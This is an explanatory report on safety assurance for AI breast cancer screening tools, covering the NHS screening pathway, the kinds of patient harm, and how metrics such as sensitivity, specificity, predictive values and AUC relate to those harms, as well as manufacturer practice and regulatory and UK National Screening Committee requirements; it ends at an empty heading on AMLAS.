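# Safety assurance of AI cancer screening tools: which performance metrics show the risk of patient harm

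## How does cancer screening work, and how can it harm patients?

Cancer screening means testing people who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. Many countries run national programmes for breast, bowel and cervical cancer, and some now offer lung screening to heavy smokers. Nearly everyone who attends is healthy, so a programme can help only a small share of the people it tests, but it can harm any of them.

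Much of the research on artificial intelligence (AI) in cancer screening concerns breast cancer. The screening test is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Developers train the AI tools on large collections of past mammograms with known outcomes. The tools then mark suspicious areas on new mammograms and score how likely it is that cancer is present. Breast screening services in England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

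### From invitation to diagnosis

In England, the NHS invites women for breast screening every three years from about age 50 until they turn 71. *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), the NHS document on how the programme should run, covers each step that follows. At a clinic or a mobile unit, a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast. If the woman mentions a lump or the mammographer notices one, this is also recorded. Under the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), the readers who examine the X-rays may call her back because of such a sign even when the images look normal. An AI model that scores only the images cannot take the sign into account.

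In double reading, two trained readers then assess the examination, and each decides whether to call the woman back for further tests (a recall) or return her to routine screening. The readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers. Usually neither finds anything suspicious, and she should get a letter within two weeks saying that she needs no further tests for now.

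When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration. In some services a third reader decides alone and in others a small panel does, as Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) describes. Services also differ over which cases they arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. With two human readers, one centre arbitrated only disagreements, which made up 3.9% of examinations. The other also arbitrated cases where both readers wanted a recall, which brought its total to 11.3%.

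Arbitration mostly reduces false alarms. Public Health England noted that an arbitrator can raise specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the process clears) but cannot raise sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom it flags). An arbitrator never sees the examinations that both readers passed. Arbitration can also lower sensitivity. When Warren and colleagues had pairs of readers arbitrate the old cases afresh, specificity with two human readers rose from 91.3% to 96.5%, but the arbitrators dismissed 7.4% of the cancers that the original screening had found. No patient's care depended on these decisions, so readers in a live clinic might behave somewhat differently.

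Double reading is standard in most organised European programmes, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study from Norway's breast screening programme. In most programmes in the United States, one reader makes the decision alone.

About 4 in every 100 women screened in England need further tests, and 1 of those 4 turns out to have cancer, according to the NHS leaflet for women, *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025). The service should offer these women an assessment appointment within three weeks of their screen, where they may have more mammograms, an ultrasound scan and a physical examination. If doubt remains, a clinician takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue drawn through a needle. If a woman has no biopsy, a second assessor should, where possible, review her case before she goes home with an all-clear. Specialists from several disciplines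 discuss every biopsy at a joint meeting.

Some biopsies find tissue that is neither cancerous nor clearly harmless. Pathologists grade these lesions B3, "of uncertain malignant potential", and clinicians usually then remove more tissue with a vacuum device. Since January 2026, NHS guidance has allowed all women to return to routine screening if this further tissue shows no malignancy. Previously, some had extra mammograms for surveillance.

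A woman with a confirmed cancer leaves the screening programme for hospital treatment. The other women wait for their next invitation. If one of them develops symptoms and is diagnosed with cancer before it comes, her cancer is called an interval cancer, and the service must review her earlier images.

### Where AI comes in

In *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2022) reviewed the early evidence for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers. They found no study that measured the accuracy of AI as a working part of a screening pathway, and the committee did not recommend its use. Researchers have since tried AI at several points in the pathway, and the consequences of an error depend a good deal on where the AI is used.

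The most cautious way to use AI is to prompt the reader. The software marks suspicious areas on the images, often with a score for each area and another for the whole examination. The reader still studies every image and makes the decision. NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2021) described several commercial products that work this way. Where a programme has only one reader, as in most of the United States, prompting is the easiest role for AI to fill because there is no second reader to replace.

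In a double-reading programme, AI can replace the second reader, and people arbitrate when its result differs from the first reader's. This saves labour, but extra arbitration offsets some of the saving. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which used a Google system, human screen readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other.

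AI can also sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them. The largest British test of this is EDITH, a randomised trial that plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists one arm in which AI replaces the second reader, one in which it sorts examinations, and a control arm with ordinary double reading. In the sorting arm, one expert checks the examinations that the AI rates as low likelihood and two experts check the rest, according to University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). At least one person looks at every image in all three arms, but in the sorting arm a cancer that the AI rates as low likelihood gets one human reading instead of two, from a reader who can see the AI's rating.

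A Spanish trial tested a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations. According to the abstract reproduced in Cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, the researchers enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. For each woman they used both standard double reading and a partly autonomous strategy that counted low-risk examinations as normal on the AI's score alone. The partly autonomous strategy spared radiologists from reading two thirds of the examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that it also raised the number of cancers found by 15% and the number of recalls by nearly as much. Because every examination was also double read, human readers could still catch a cancer that the AI had cleared. A service that adopted the strategy would lose that protection, and a cancer with a low score would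 be missed until the woman noticed symptoms or came to her next screen.

The opposite arrangement uses AI to catch cancers that human readers miss. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the examination, two or three senior readers reviewed it. AI used this way can only add recalls, so its direct risks are needless tests and treatment.

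### What can go wrong for the patient

Screening misses cancers, either because readers overlook them or because they do not show on the image. According to Freeman and colleagues, it misses 15% to 35% of the cancers present in screened women. The leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening* says this happens "very rarely". The two statements can be reconciled because the first concerns women with cancer and the second concerns everyone screened. If a service finds 9 cancers per 1,000 women screened and misses 15% to 35% of those present, it misses roughly 2 to 5 per 1,000.

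A woman whose cancer is missed may lose months or years of treatment time, and the all-clear may make her slower to act on a lump. A wrong all-clear can't be recognised on the day, so finding missed cancers requires follow-up. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted 723 cancers. The original screen had found 352, another 136 were diagnosed between screens (interval cancers), and 235 were found at the next screening round, three years later. Many of the 371 cancers found after the original screen were probably absent or invisible at the time. The NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) describes interval cancers as inevitable in any programme, but treats a high proportion of them as a sign that screening will prevent fewer deaths.

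A false alarm shows up much sooner. The woman learns within days or weeks that she needs more tests, and in most cases learns soon afterwards that she does not have cancer. In between, she may have more X-rays, a needle biopsy and, occasionally, surgery to remove something harmless. To limit distress, the NHS has a rule that recall letters should not arrive on a Friday or at a weekend, when a worried woman would struggle to reach the clinic. About 4 in 100 screened women are recalled, which, based on the attendance figures above, means well over 60,000 false alarms a year in England. False alarms are the most common of the harms and, for most of the women concerned, much less serious than a missed cancer.

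Overdiagnosis happens when screening correctly finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death in the woman's lifetime. Doctors usually cannot tell which cancers these are, so they offer treatment, and she goes through surgery, drugs or radiotherapy for no benefit. The NHS leaflet calls this the main risk of breast screening. The patient will probably never find out, because to her it looks like a cancer caught early. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing the number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups over many years. AI could make it more or less common by changing the mix of cancers that screening finds, a concern that Freeman and colleagues raised.

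Waiting for assessment can also harm patients. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. Screening and assessment use many of the same staff, so each unnecessary recall takes up a clinic appointment that a woman with cancer might have had. The delay affects everyone in the queue but matters most to the women who have cancer. Managers can see the queue lengthen within weeks, but any effect on survival takes years to appear and may affect some groups more than others. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a study in a clinic for disadvantaged patients, calls slow follow-up after an abnormal screen a well-established contributor to unequal outcomes in breast cancer.

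These different delays affect what a trial can report and when. EDITH's primary outcomes are the cancer detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women screened) and the recall rate (the share of women called back), which are both available once the screening episode closes. The researchers will follow the women for another four years to learn who develops cancer later, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH* page.

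### Safety assurance, hazards and safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power have long had to show in advance that a system is safe. This work, called safety assurance, involves finding out how a system could hurt people, reducing the chance that it does, and gathering evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It starts from hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as a woman with cancer being told that her screen is clear. For each hazard, the people responsible set safety requirements, the conditions that must hold to keep the hazard acceptably unlikely. They then set out the argument that the system is safe, with its evidence, in a safety case. A safety case always concerns a stated use in a stated setting, so one that covers AI as a prompt for two readers gives little support for letting the same AI clear examinations by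 itself.

A false all-clear can have many causes, several of them outside the software. The AI may give a cancer a low score and the human reader may agree. An image may never reach the archive. Arbitrators may overrule a correct flag, or the letter may never go out after a correct decision to recall. NHS services already guard against some of these failures. The checks in the programme's *Right results pathway* include comparing the number of images in the archive with the number taken and confirming that every woman's episode has closed. AI adds new ways for screening to fail. The Google system could not process 8.7% of the examinations that Warren and colleagues selected, including those of women with breast implants and those with more or fewer than four images. A service using it would need a dependable way to send such examinations to two human readers.

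Safety therefore depends on the whole pathway from invitation to diagnosis, and testing the AI alone cannot establish it. Before arbitration, for example, the first reader and the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later surfaced as interval cancers, about twice the share that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration the figure was 8.8%, against 5.9% for the human pair. The arbitrators had dismissed most of these early warnings, along with most of the false alarms, so specificity in the AI arm rose from 88.2% to 96.8%. A hospital that bought the system based on the figures before arbitration would have expected far more early detections and needless recalls than it got.

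## What do the standard performance figures measure?

Hospitals buy AI systems, and regulators approve them, using figures that come from sorting women into four groups. A woman with cancer is a true positive (TP) if the test flags her and a false negative (FN) if it clears her. A woman without cancer is a false positive (FP) if the test flags her and a true negative (TN) if it clears her.

Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer. It recalls 400 women and finds cancer in 60 of them.

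| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled | 60 (TP) | 340 (FP) | 400 |
| Cleared | 20 (FN) | 9,580 (TN) | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

These round numbers are close to those in real programmes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) estimated that double reading without AI in Germany led to 38.3 recalls and 5.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, with cancer in 14.9% of those recalled. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) counted cancers in 0.8% of 257,671 examinations in one Danish region.

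### The formulas

| Figure | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 80 = 75% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,580 / 9,920 = 96.6% |
| Recall rate | (TP + FP) / everyone screened | 400 / 10,000 = 4% |
| Cancer detection rate | 1,000 × TP / everyone screened | 6 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 400 = 15% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,580 / 9,600 = 99.8% |
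| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone screened | 9,640 / 10,000 = 96.4% |

The first six formulas match those in *BCSC Standard Definitions, Version 4* (2025), from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. Accuracy is more common in machine learning.

Sensitivity and specificity have very different denominators, so a percentage point represents a different number of women in each. In the example, a point of sensitivity represents less than one woman with cancer, while a point of specificity represents 99 women with a false alarm. There are 17 false alarms for every missed cancer, although someone who sees 75% sensitivity beside 96.6% specificity might think false alarms are less common.

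The two predictive values measure how likely a test result is to be correct, so they apply to a woman who knows only her result. In the example, a woman's chance of having cancer is 1 in 125 before the test. It rises to 15% if she is recalled and falls to about 1 in 480 if she is cleared.

Because cancer is rare, negative predictive value is high regardless of how well the test performs. If the service cleared all 10,000 women without reading any images, its negative predictive value would still be 99.2%. In the Danish data, one radiologist reading alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, compared with 73.9% for double reading with arbitration. The single reader therefore missed about one more cancer in every ten, but the negative predictive values were almost the same, at 99.7% and 99.8%.

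Accuracy is an even worse measure. Clearing all 10,000 women would be correct for 9,920 of them, an accuracy of 99.2%, but would find no cancer. The service in the example finds 60 cancers but has a lower accuracy, 96.4%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) warns that accuracy can mislead in this way wherever one class is much rarer than the other.

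Neither the recall rate nor the cancer detection rate measures how many cancers a service missed. A service with a detection rate of 6 per 1,000 could have missed 20 cancers or 60.

Several of these figures also depend on the stage at which researchers count a result as positive. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium distinguishes three positive predictive values (PPVs): the share with cancer among women with an abnormal screen, among women advised to have a biopsy, and among women who have one. In the German control group, 14.9% of recalled women had cancer, against 59.2% of those who had a biopsy. A "PPV" on a product sheet could be either figure if the sheet doesn't name the stage.

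The choice of stage matters for safety too. Suppose a reader recalls a woman with cancer for further tests, the clinic wrongly clears her, and doctors diagnose the cancer eight months later. She counts as a true positive on the first reading of her images, despite the false all-clear, but as a false negative on the final result after all the tests. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium prefers the final result for sensitivity and detection rate because it covers the whole screening episode, while US radiology guidelines use the first reading. An AI model that only scores images isn't used in the later tests, so its own sensitivity can't include errors made in them.

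The NHS Breast Screening Programme sets limits for several of these figures in England. Services should recall fewer than 9% of women at their first screen, and at least 8% of those recalled should have cancer. At later screens, services should recall fewer than 4%, and at least 24% of those recalled should have cancer. The example's positive predictive value of 15% would meet the standard for first screens but not for later ones. At first screens, fewer than 1.5 women per 1,000 should go on to have surgery to remove tissue that turns out to be harmless. At later screens, the figure should be fewer than 1 per 1,000.

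### The two meanings of "recall"

In machine learning, sensitivity is also called "recall" and positive predictive value is also called "precision". In screening, "recall" means calling a woman back, so the service in the example has a recall of 75% in a computer science paper and 4% in a screening report.

Higher recall is good in machine learning, where the word means sensitivity, but usually unwelcome in screening, where it means calling women back for tests. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. If sensitivity rises from 75% to 80%, the service finds four more cancers. If the recall rate rises from 4% to 5%, another 100 women come back for tests, and most of them will probably be healthy. A vendor's claim that its product "improves recall" could refer to either measure. Some screening bodies avoid the word. The US consortium's formula list uses "abnormal interpretation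 rate", and the NHS standards use "rate of referral to assessment".

Machine-learning papers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, F1 is 0.25. It is low because precision is low, which is unavoidable when screening for something this rare. F1 does not count missed cancers and false alarms separately.

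"Detection rate" can also be ambiguous. Elhakim and colleagues give a detection rate of 5.9 per 1,000 mammograms in their text, but the "cancer detection rates" in one of their tables, such as 63.7%, are sensitivities, the shares of all cancers that were detected.

### Thresholds, ROC curves and AUC

An AI model gives each examination a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold above which an examination is flagged. The four counts depend on this threshold, and so do sensitivity and specificity. The system in the Danish study, Transpara, scores examinations from 0 to 10 and has no built-in threshold for independent reading, so the researchers tried two. At a threshold of 9.57, sensitivity was 63.7% and specificity was 96.5%. At 9.71, sensitivity fell to 58.6% and specificity rose to 97.8%.

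Among 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, the lower threshold would flag about 4 more women with cancer and about 130 more without it. Which threshold is safer depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, which the scores don't measure.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a model performs at every possible threshold. *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on testing medical devices, describes how to draw one. The analyst calculates sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, and joins the points. At a very high threshold the model flags nobody, which puts the point in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs to the top right corner, where the model flags everyone. The two Danish thresholds are two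 points on one such curve, at false positive rates of 2.2% and 3.5%.

AUC is the area under this curve. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without. Suppose three women with cancer score 9, 7 and 4, and four women without cancer score 8, 3, 2 and 1. The woman with cancer has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. A model that scored at random would get about 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a second interpretation, the average sensitivity over all possible false positive rates.

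AUC summarises a model's performance across all thresholds, so developers can use it to compare models before choosing a threshold. It doesn't measure how many cancers a model would miss or how many false alarms it would raise at the threshold a screening service uses, and a model with a higher AUC can still do worse at that threshold.

### Test sets with extra cancers

Ten thousand ordinary screening examinations contain about 80 cancers, too few to show how well a model detects cancers of different types and sizes. Researchers therefore often build enriched test sets, in which cancers are far more common than in real screening.

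If the test from the example has the same sensitivity and specificity but 40% of 10,000 examinations show cancer, it flags 3,000 of the 4,000 cancers and about 206 of the 6,000 women without cancer. Positive predictive value rises from 15% in screening to about 94% (3,000 / 3,206), and the F1 score rises from 0.25 to 0.83, although the test itself is no better.

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 75% / 3.43%, or about 22. A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by this number, so the odds after a flag depend on the odds before it. In the screening example, the odds start at 80 to 9,920 and end at 60 to 340, which is a 15% chance of cancer. In the enriched set, they start at 4,000 to 6,000 and end at nearly 15 to 1, which is about a 94% chance.

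*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old Swedish mammograms, half from women with cancer. The original radiologists had recalled 238 of these women, of whom 232 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 97%. Their sensitivity on this set was 61% and their specificity 98%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, their positive predictive value would be about 24% in a population where 0.8% of women have cancer.

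Sensitivity and specificity do not in principle depend on how common cancer is, but people may read differently when they keep seeing cancers. Three radiologists reread the same 758 mammograms without AI and without knowing the share of cancers. Their sensitivity was 81%, compared with 61% in the original readings, but their specificity was only 67%. At that specificity, routine screening would produce more than 3,200 false alarms per 10,000 women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to flag mammograms more readily. The readers also lacked the earlier images and symptom notes that the original readers had, so the high share of cancers may not explain the whole change. Either way, a developer who compares an AI model with radiologists on such a set may be comparing it with people who would read quite differently in a clinic.

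Enriched sets can still give realistic figures if analysts correct for the higher share of cancers. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Swedish screening records. It compared about 41,000 consecutive examinations with a set of 5,201 that had the same number of cancers but far fewer healthy women. Giving each healthy examination more weight, to restore the real share of cancers, made the smaller set's results statistically similar to those of the larger one. US approval rules restrict enrichment. A test set must represent typical patients, with extra cases only where important groups would otherwise be too small, according to a record from the US regulator, the FDA, for a product by the company DeepHealth (2025).

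### How researchers establish who had cancer

All these calculations require knowing which women had cancer. The method for deciding this is called the reference standard. For women who have a biopsy, it is the pathologist's finding. Women with clear mammograms do not have biopsies, so researchers wait to see whether cancer appears. Elhakim and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if pathology confirmed it at screening, or before her next screen within 24 months, and as cancer-free if none appeared in that time.

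The length of follow-up has a large effect on measured sensitivity. Under NHS standards, invasive interval cancers should stay below 0.65 per 1,000 women screened in the first year after a screen, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third. Suppose a service finds 60 cancers in 10,000 women and has interval cancers exactly at these limits. On average, 6.5 interval cancers will have been diagnosed after one year, 20.5 after two and 37 after three. The service's sensitivity is 90% with one year of follow-up, 75% with two and 62% with three, although the same readers looked at the same images. Specificity barely changes, because a few dozen women make little difference to a group of more than 9,900 without cancer.

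Schurz and colleagues found an even steeper fall in the Swedish records. Radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. Sweden screens women every two years, so the longer periods also include cancers found at the next screening round. US programmes usually report one-year figures, so a US sensitivity of 75% is a weaker result than a Swedish 75% over two years.

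Some studies leave out interval cancers altogether. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, covers six studies with error rates for AI. Two of them counted only the cancers found at screening, and the other four added interval cancers over 12 or 24 months. The Danish results show how much this matters:

| Sensitivity | Screen-detected cancers only | With interval cancers to 24 months |
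| --- | --- | --- |
| Double reading with arbitration | 100% | 73.9% |
| One radiologist | 85.3% | 63.7% |
| AI alone, lower threshold | 78.6% | 63.7% |

Double reading scores 100% in the first column by definition, since a screen-detected cancer is one that double reading found. The AI scores well below a single radiologist in that column, but the two are level once interval cancers are included, because the AI flagged 24.7% of those and the radiologist flagged 6.9%.

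Studies of old mammograms tend to favour radiologists for another reason. When the original readers recalled a woman with cancer, a biopsy soon confirmed it. A woman flagged only by the AI had no further tests at the time, so the flag counts as a false alarm unless cancer appears before follow-up ends. Eisemann and colleagues list these unknown outcomes as a limitation of retrospective research. Schurz and colleagues found that three AI systems did worse than radiologists with 12 or 24 months of follow-up but matched them at 36, and concluded that three years is the shortest fair period. Their argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a fair test would show the AI and the radiologists to be equal. But they are surely right that one year is too short for a fair comparison.

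Longer follow-up introduces a different error, because a cancer diagnosed three years after a screen may not have been there at the time. Even some interval cancers show nothing suspicious on the screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images for 46 interval cancers. They judged that 17% were plain misses, 41% had shown nothing suspicious, and the rest had shown only minimal signs. All 46 count as false negatives in the sensitivity formula, but better reading could have caught only some of them.

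It is also debatable whether an AI flag on an examination that came before an interval cancer should count as a success. The Norwegian study *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports results with every interval cancer counted as a miss, and again with interval cancers counted as successes if the AI would have sent the examination for further review. The second method shows how many more cancers the AI might help detect, but it assumes that reviewers would have agreed with the flags. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators dismissed most such flags.

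Gaps in the records can raise sensitivity too. If a woman's interval cancer never reaches the database, she counts as a true negative instead of a false negative. The UK study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local services' records of interval cancers can be incomplete, and the researchers had to add known cases to match each service's reported rate. Small differences in follow-up rules have a similar effect. Under the US consortium's rule, follow-up ends at the next screening mammogram. If a woman has a clear screen in January and another screen finds cancer in November, the January result is a true negative. The American College of Radiology's rule always requires a full year of follow-up, so the same result is a false negative.

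Follow-up is also poor at revealing missed cancers that cause no symptoms. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, often can't be felt. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that double reading in Denmark found all 211 recorded cases, but any case the readers missed would probably have stayed hidden for the two years of follow-up and so not been recorded.

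None of the formulas accounts for overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosed cancers count as true positives, so finding more of them raises sensitivity, detection rate and positive predictive value.

| Figure | Harm it bears on | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Missed cancers | False alarms; cancers that appear after follow-up ends; how dangerous each missed cancer is |
| Specificity | False alarms | Missed cancers; what each false alarm leads to, from an extra X-ray to surgery |
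| Recall rate | False alarms; queues at assessment clinics | Missed cancers; how many recalled women have cancer |
| Cancer detection rate | Missed cancers, but only indirectly | The number missed; overdiagnosis |
| Positive predictive value of recall | False alarms for each cancer found | Cleared women; any difference between the share of cancers in the test set and in real screening |
| Positive predictive value of biopsy | Needless biopsies | Women recalled without a biopsy; missed cancers |
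| Negative predictive value | False all-clears | Large differences in sensitivity, which barely move it when cancer is rare |
| Interval cancer rate | Missed cancers that surface before the next screen | Whether the cancer was visible at screening; missed cancers without symptoms |
| Accuracy | Missed cancers and false alarms, added together | Which of the two errors occurred |
| AUC | None directly | The operating threshold, and so the number of errors of either kind |

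## How do developers choose metrics and link them to patient safety?

None of these figures measures harm directly, so developers have to decide which ones count as evidence that a product is safe. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked two manufacturers how they make this decision.

### Two manufacturers and their metrics

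Manufacturer A had built AI to act as the second reader of mammograms. Manufacturer B's product predicts which patients are most likely to need emergency care, and the firm's own staff then coach those patients to look after their health. This product is unrelated to cancer. The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each firm and worked through a prepared list of questions. The firms answered some questions in writing because they had to consult colleagues.

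Manufacturer A checked recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity and specificity each time it installed the product at a new site. It ran its current model on the site's data and recalibrated the model if the results were poor. The software did not process examinations it could not read, such as those with too few images.

Manufacturer B required an AUC above 0.80, which does not limit how many patients the software misses at the threshold in use. The firm also wanted no false negatives associated with extreme events such as death, and similar performance across patient groups.

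The rule about deaths comes closest to a safety requirement, because it is defined in terms of a harm. But software that flagged everyone would satisfy it, and passing it is weak evidence of safety if the test data contain few deaths. If the software flags all 30 patients in a test who later died, its true miss rate for such patients could still be nearly 10%.

Both firms assumed that a model with good performance figures was safe. They reasoned that a false negative could harm a patient, so a model with fewer of them must be safer. Neither had first identified the hazards in the care pathway and used them to work out what figures its model had to reach. Laher and colleagues worried that general figures might not suit every type of patient, in which case a model could meet its targets and still make the wider system less safe.

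Manufacturer A defended its approach by saying that "it is difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety", meaning that a model is safer if its yes-or-no decisions are more accurate. A second reader that misses fewer cancers and raises no more false alarms is indeed safer if nothing else changes. But other things do change, and the benefit depends on which cancers the AI finds and what the arbitrators do with its flags. The firm accepted that safety involves more than metrics, and said that its deployment methods and new workflows covered the rest. So the disagreement is fairly narrow. Both sides think the pathway matters, but the researchers also want to use an analysis of the pathway to set the performance figures the model must reach.

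Manufacturer B suggested that developers record the effects of optimising for a particular metric. Optimising for fewer false negatives, for example, will raise sensitivity and lower positive predictive value. The firm also warned that engineers want to deploy models and may see safety as extra work, so any new paperwork should take little of their time.

The review covers only two firms, one of which works in screening, and it relies on the firms' own descriptions of what they do. Three of its six authors worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, whose products match the two descriptions. Another author had helped to write AMLAS, the safety method that the review recommends, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the review. The review therefore can't show how common these practices are, but it does show that a firm could have a breast screening product ready for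 use, and be following the existing rules, without having derived its metrics from hazards.

### What regulators require

Manufacturer A said that regulatory requirements influenced its trade-offs between metrics, but gave few details because of intellectual property concerns. Some of that influence is clear from the published rules.

Four device categories in the US federal regulations (eCFR) can apply to software that reads mammograms. Three cover software that detects suspicious areas, assesses how suspicious they are, or does both. For these, the manufacturer must show that readers perform better with the software than without it, using "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures". The regulations give ROC plots, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios as examples, but they set no minimum for any of these and leave the choice of measures to the manufacturer. The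 fourth category covers triage software, which tells clinicians which images to read first. Its manufacturer might show that clinicians reach urgent cases sooner when they use it.

Manufacturers in all four categories must also submit a hazard analysis as part of the software documentation, which also includes the specifications and a traceability analysis. The traceability analysis normally tracks each requirement through design and testing. A manufacturer could use these documents to connect its accuracy targets to hazards, but the rules do not explicitly require it to do so.

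Regulators' preferred study designs also affect which metric developers choose. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, health authorities often expect a fully crossed multi-reader, multi-case study, in which every reader assesses every case. Readers differ in how readily they recall women, so a developer planning such a study has a good reason to choose AUC, which allows a comparison that does not depend on each reader's threshold for recall.

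None of the four US categories covers AI that replaces a reader. The rules are written for tools that assist a clinician, who still reads the images and makes the decision, so the main test is whether the clinician does better with the AI's help. But a European service that wants AI as its second reader needs to know how many cancers the remaining human reader and the AI together will miss.

The FDA examines performance tests closely. In April 2026 it refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that over several years the agency had put every application in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe.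 The FDA replied that in screening mammography a doctor can't definitively tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also objected to the exemption, arguing that a model's performance depends on the patients, the prevalence of disease and the workflow around it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more general. It requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a product's life and provide clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh them, but it does not list accuracy measures for mammography software. Great Britain has its own device regulations but also accepts many products with the EU's CE mark. Manufacturer A was following the CE marking process when Laher and colleagues interviewed it.

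### What the UK screening committee asks for

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) has been much more specific about metrics than regulators have. Regulators decide only whether a company may sell a product, while the UK NSC considers whether a screening programme should use it.

*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since withdrawn, sets out the committee's early preferences. The committee considered results at clinically relevant thresholds more useful than AUC. It wanted these results to come from UK screening data that had no added cancers and that the developer had not used for training. The AI was to be compared with double reading and arbitration, ideally with several AI systems tested on the same women. The test also had to be large enough for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be acceptable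 for both sensitivity and specificity, so a high average from a small study would not be enough.

The committee gave priority to interval cancers. Finding one earlier, at screening, is likely to help the woman, and it cannot be overdiagnosis because the cancer would have caused symptoms anyway. A developer would get less credit for finding more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, which might never have caused symptoms. If an AI system found a substantially different mix of cancers from the existing programme, the committee would accept only interval cancer rates or longer follow-up of the women's outcomes, because accuracy figures alone would not be enough.

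Later in 2021, the committee decided not to recommend AI. UK NSC's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) lists the lack of good UK studies among the reasons. Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, urged a gradual introduction, starting with triage. The committee replied that each use of AI raises different problems, which researchers should study before a service adopts that use.

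In *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), Taylor-Phillips, Seedat and colleagues wrote that sensitivity alone is not informative enough, and asked for evidence on interval cancers and the types of cancer found. They also wanted specificity to stay the same or improve. They regarded multi-reader studies on enriched test sets as biased, because radiologists behave differently in a laboratory. The screening committee may therefore give little weight to the kind of study that device regulators often expect from developers.

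This is still broadly the committee's position. The UK NSC's *Breast cancer* page refers readers to the 2021 conclusion and the 2022 statement, and mentions the committee's part in setting up the EDITH trial. It gives 2025 to 2026 as the expected date of the next breast screening review. The committee has also published the *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes*, which covers the measures that a cancer screening trial can report before it has data on deaths.

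### Starting from hazards: AMLAS

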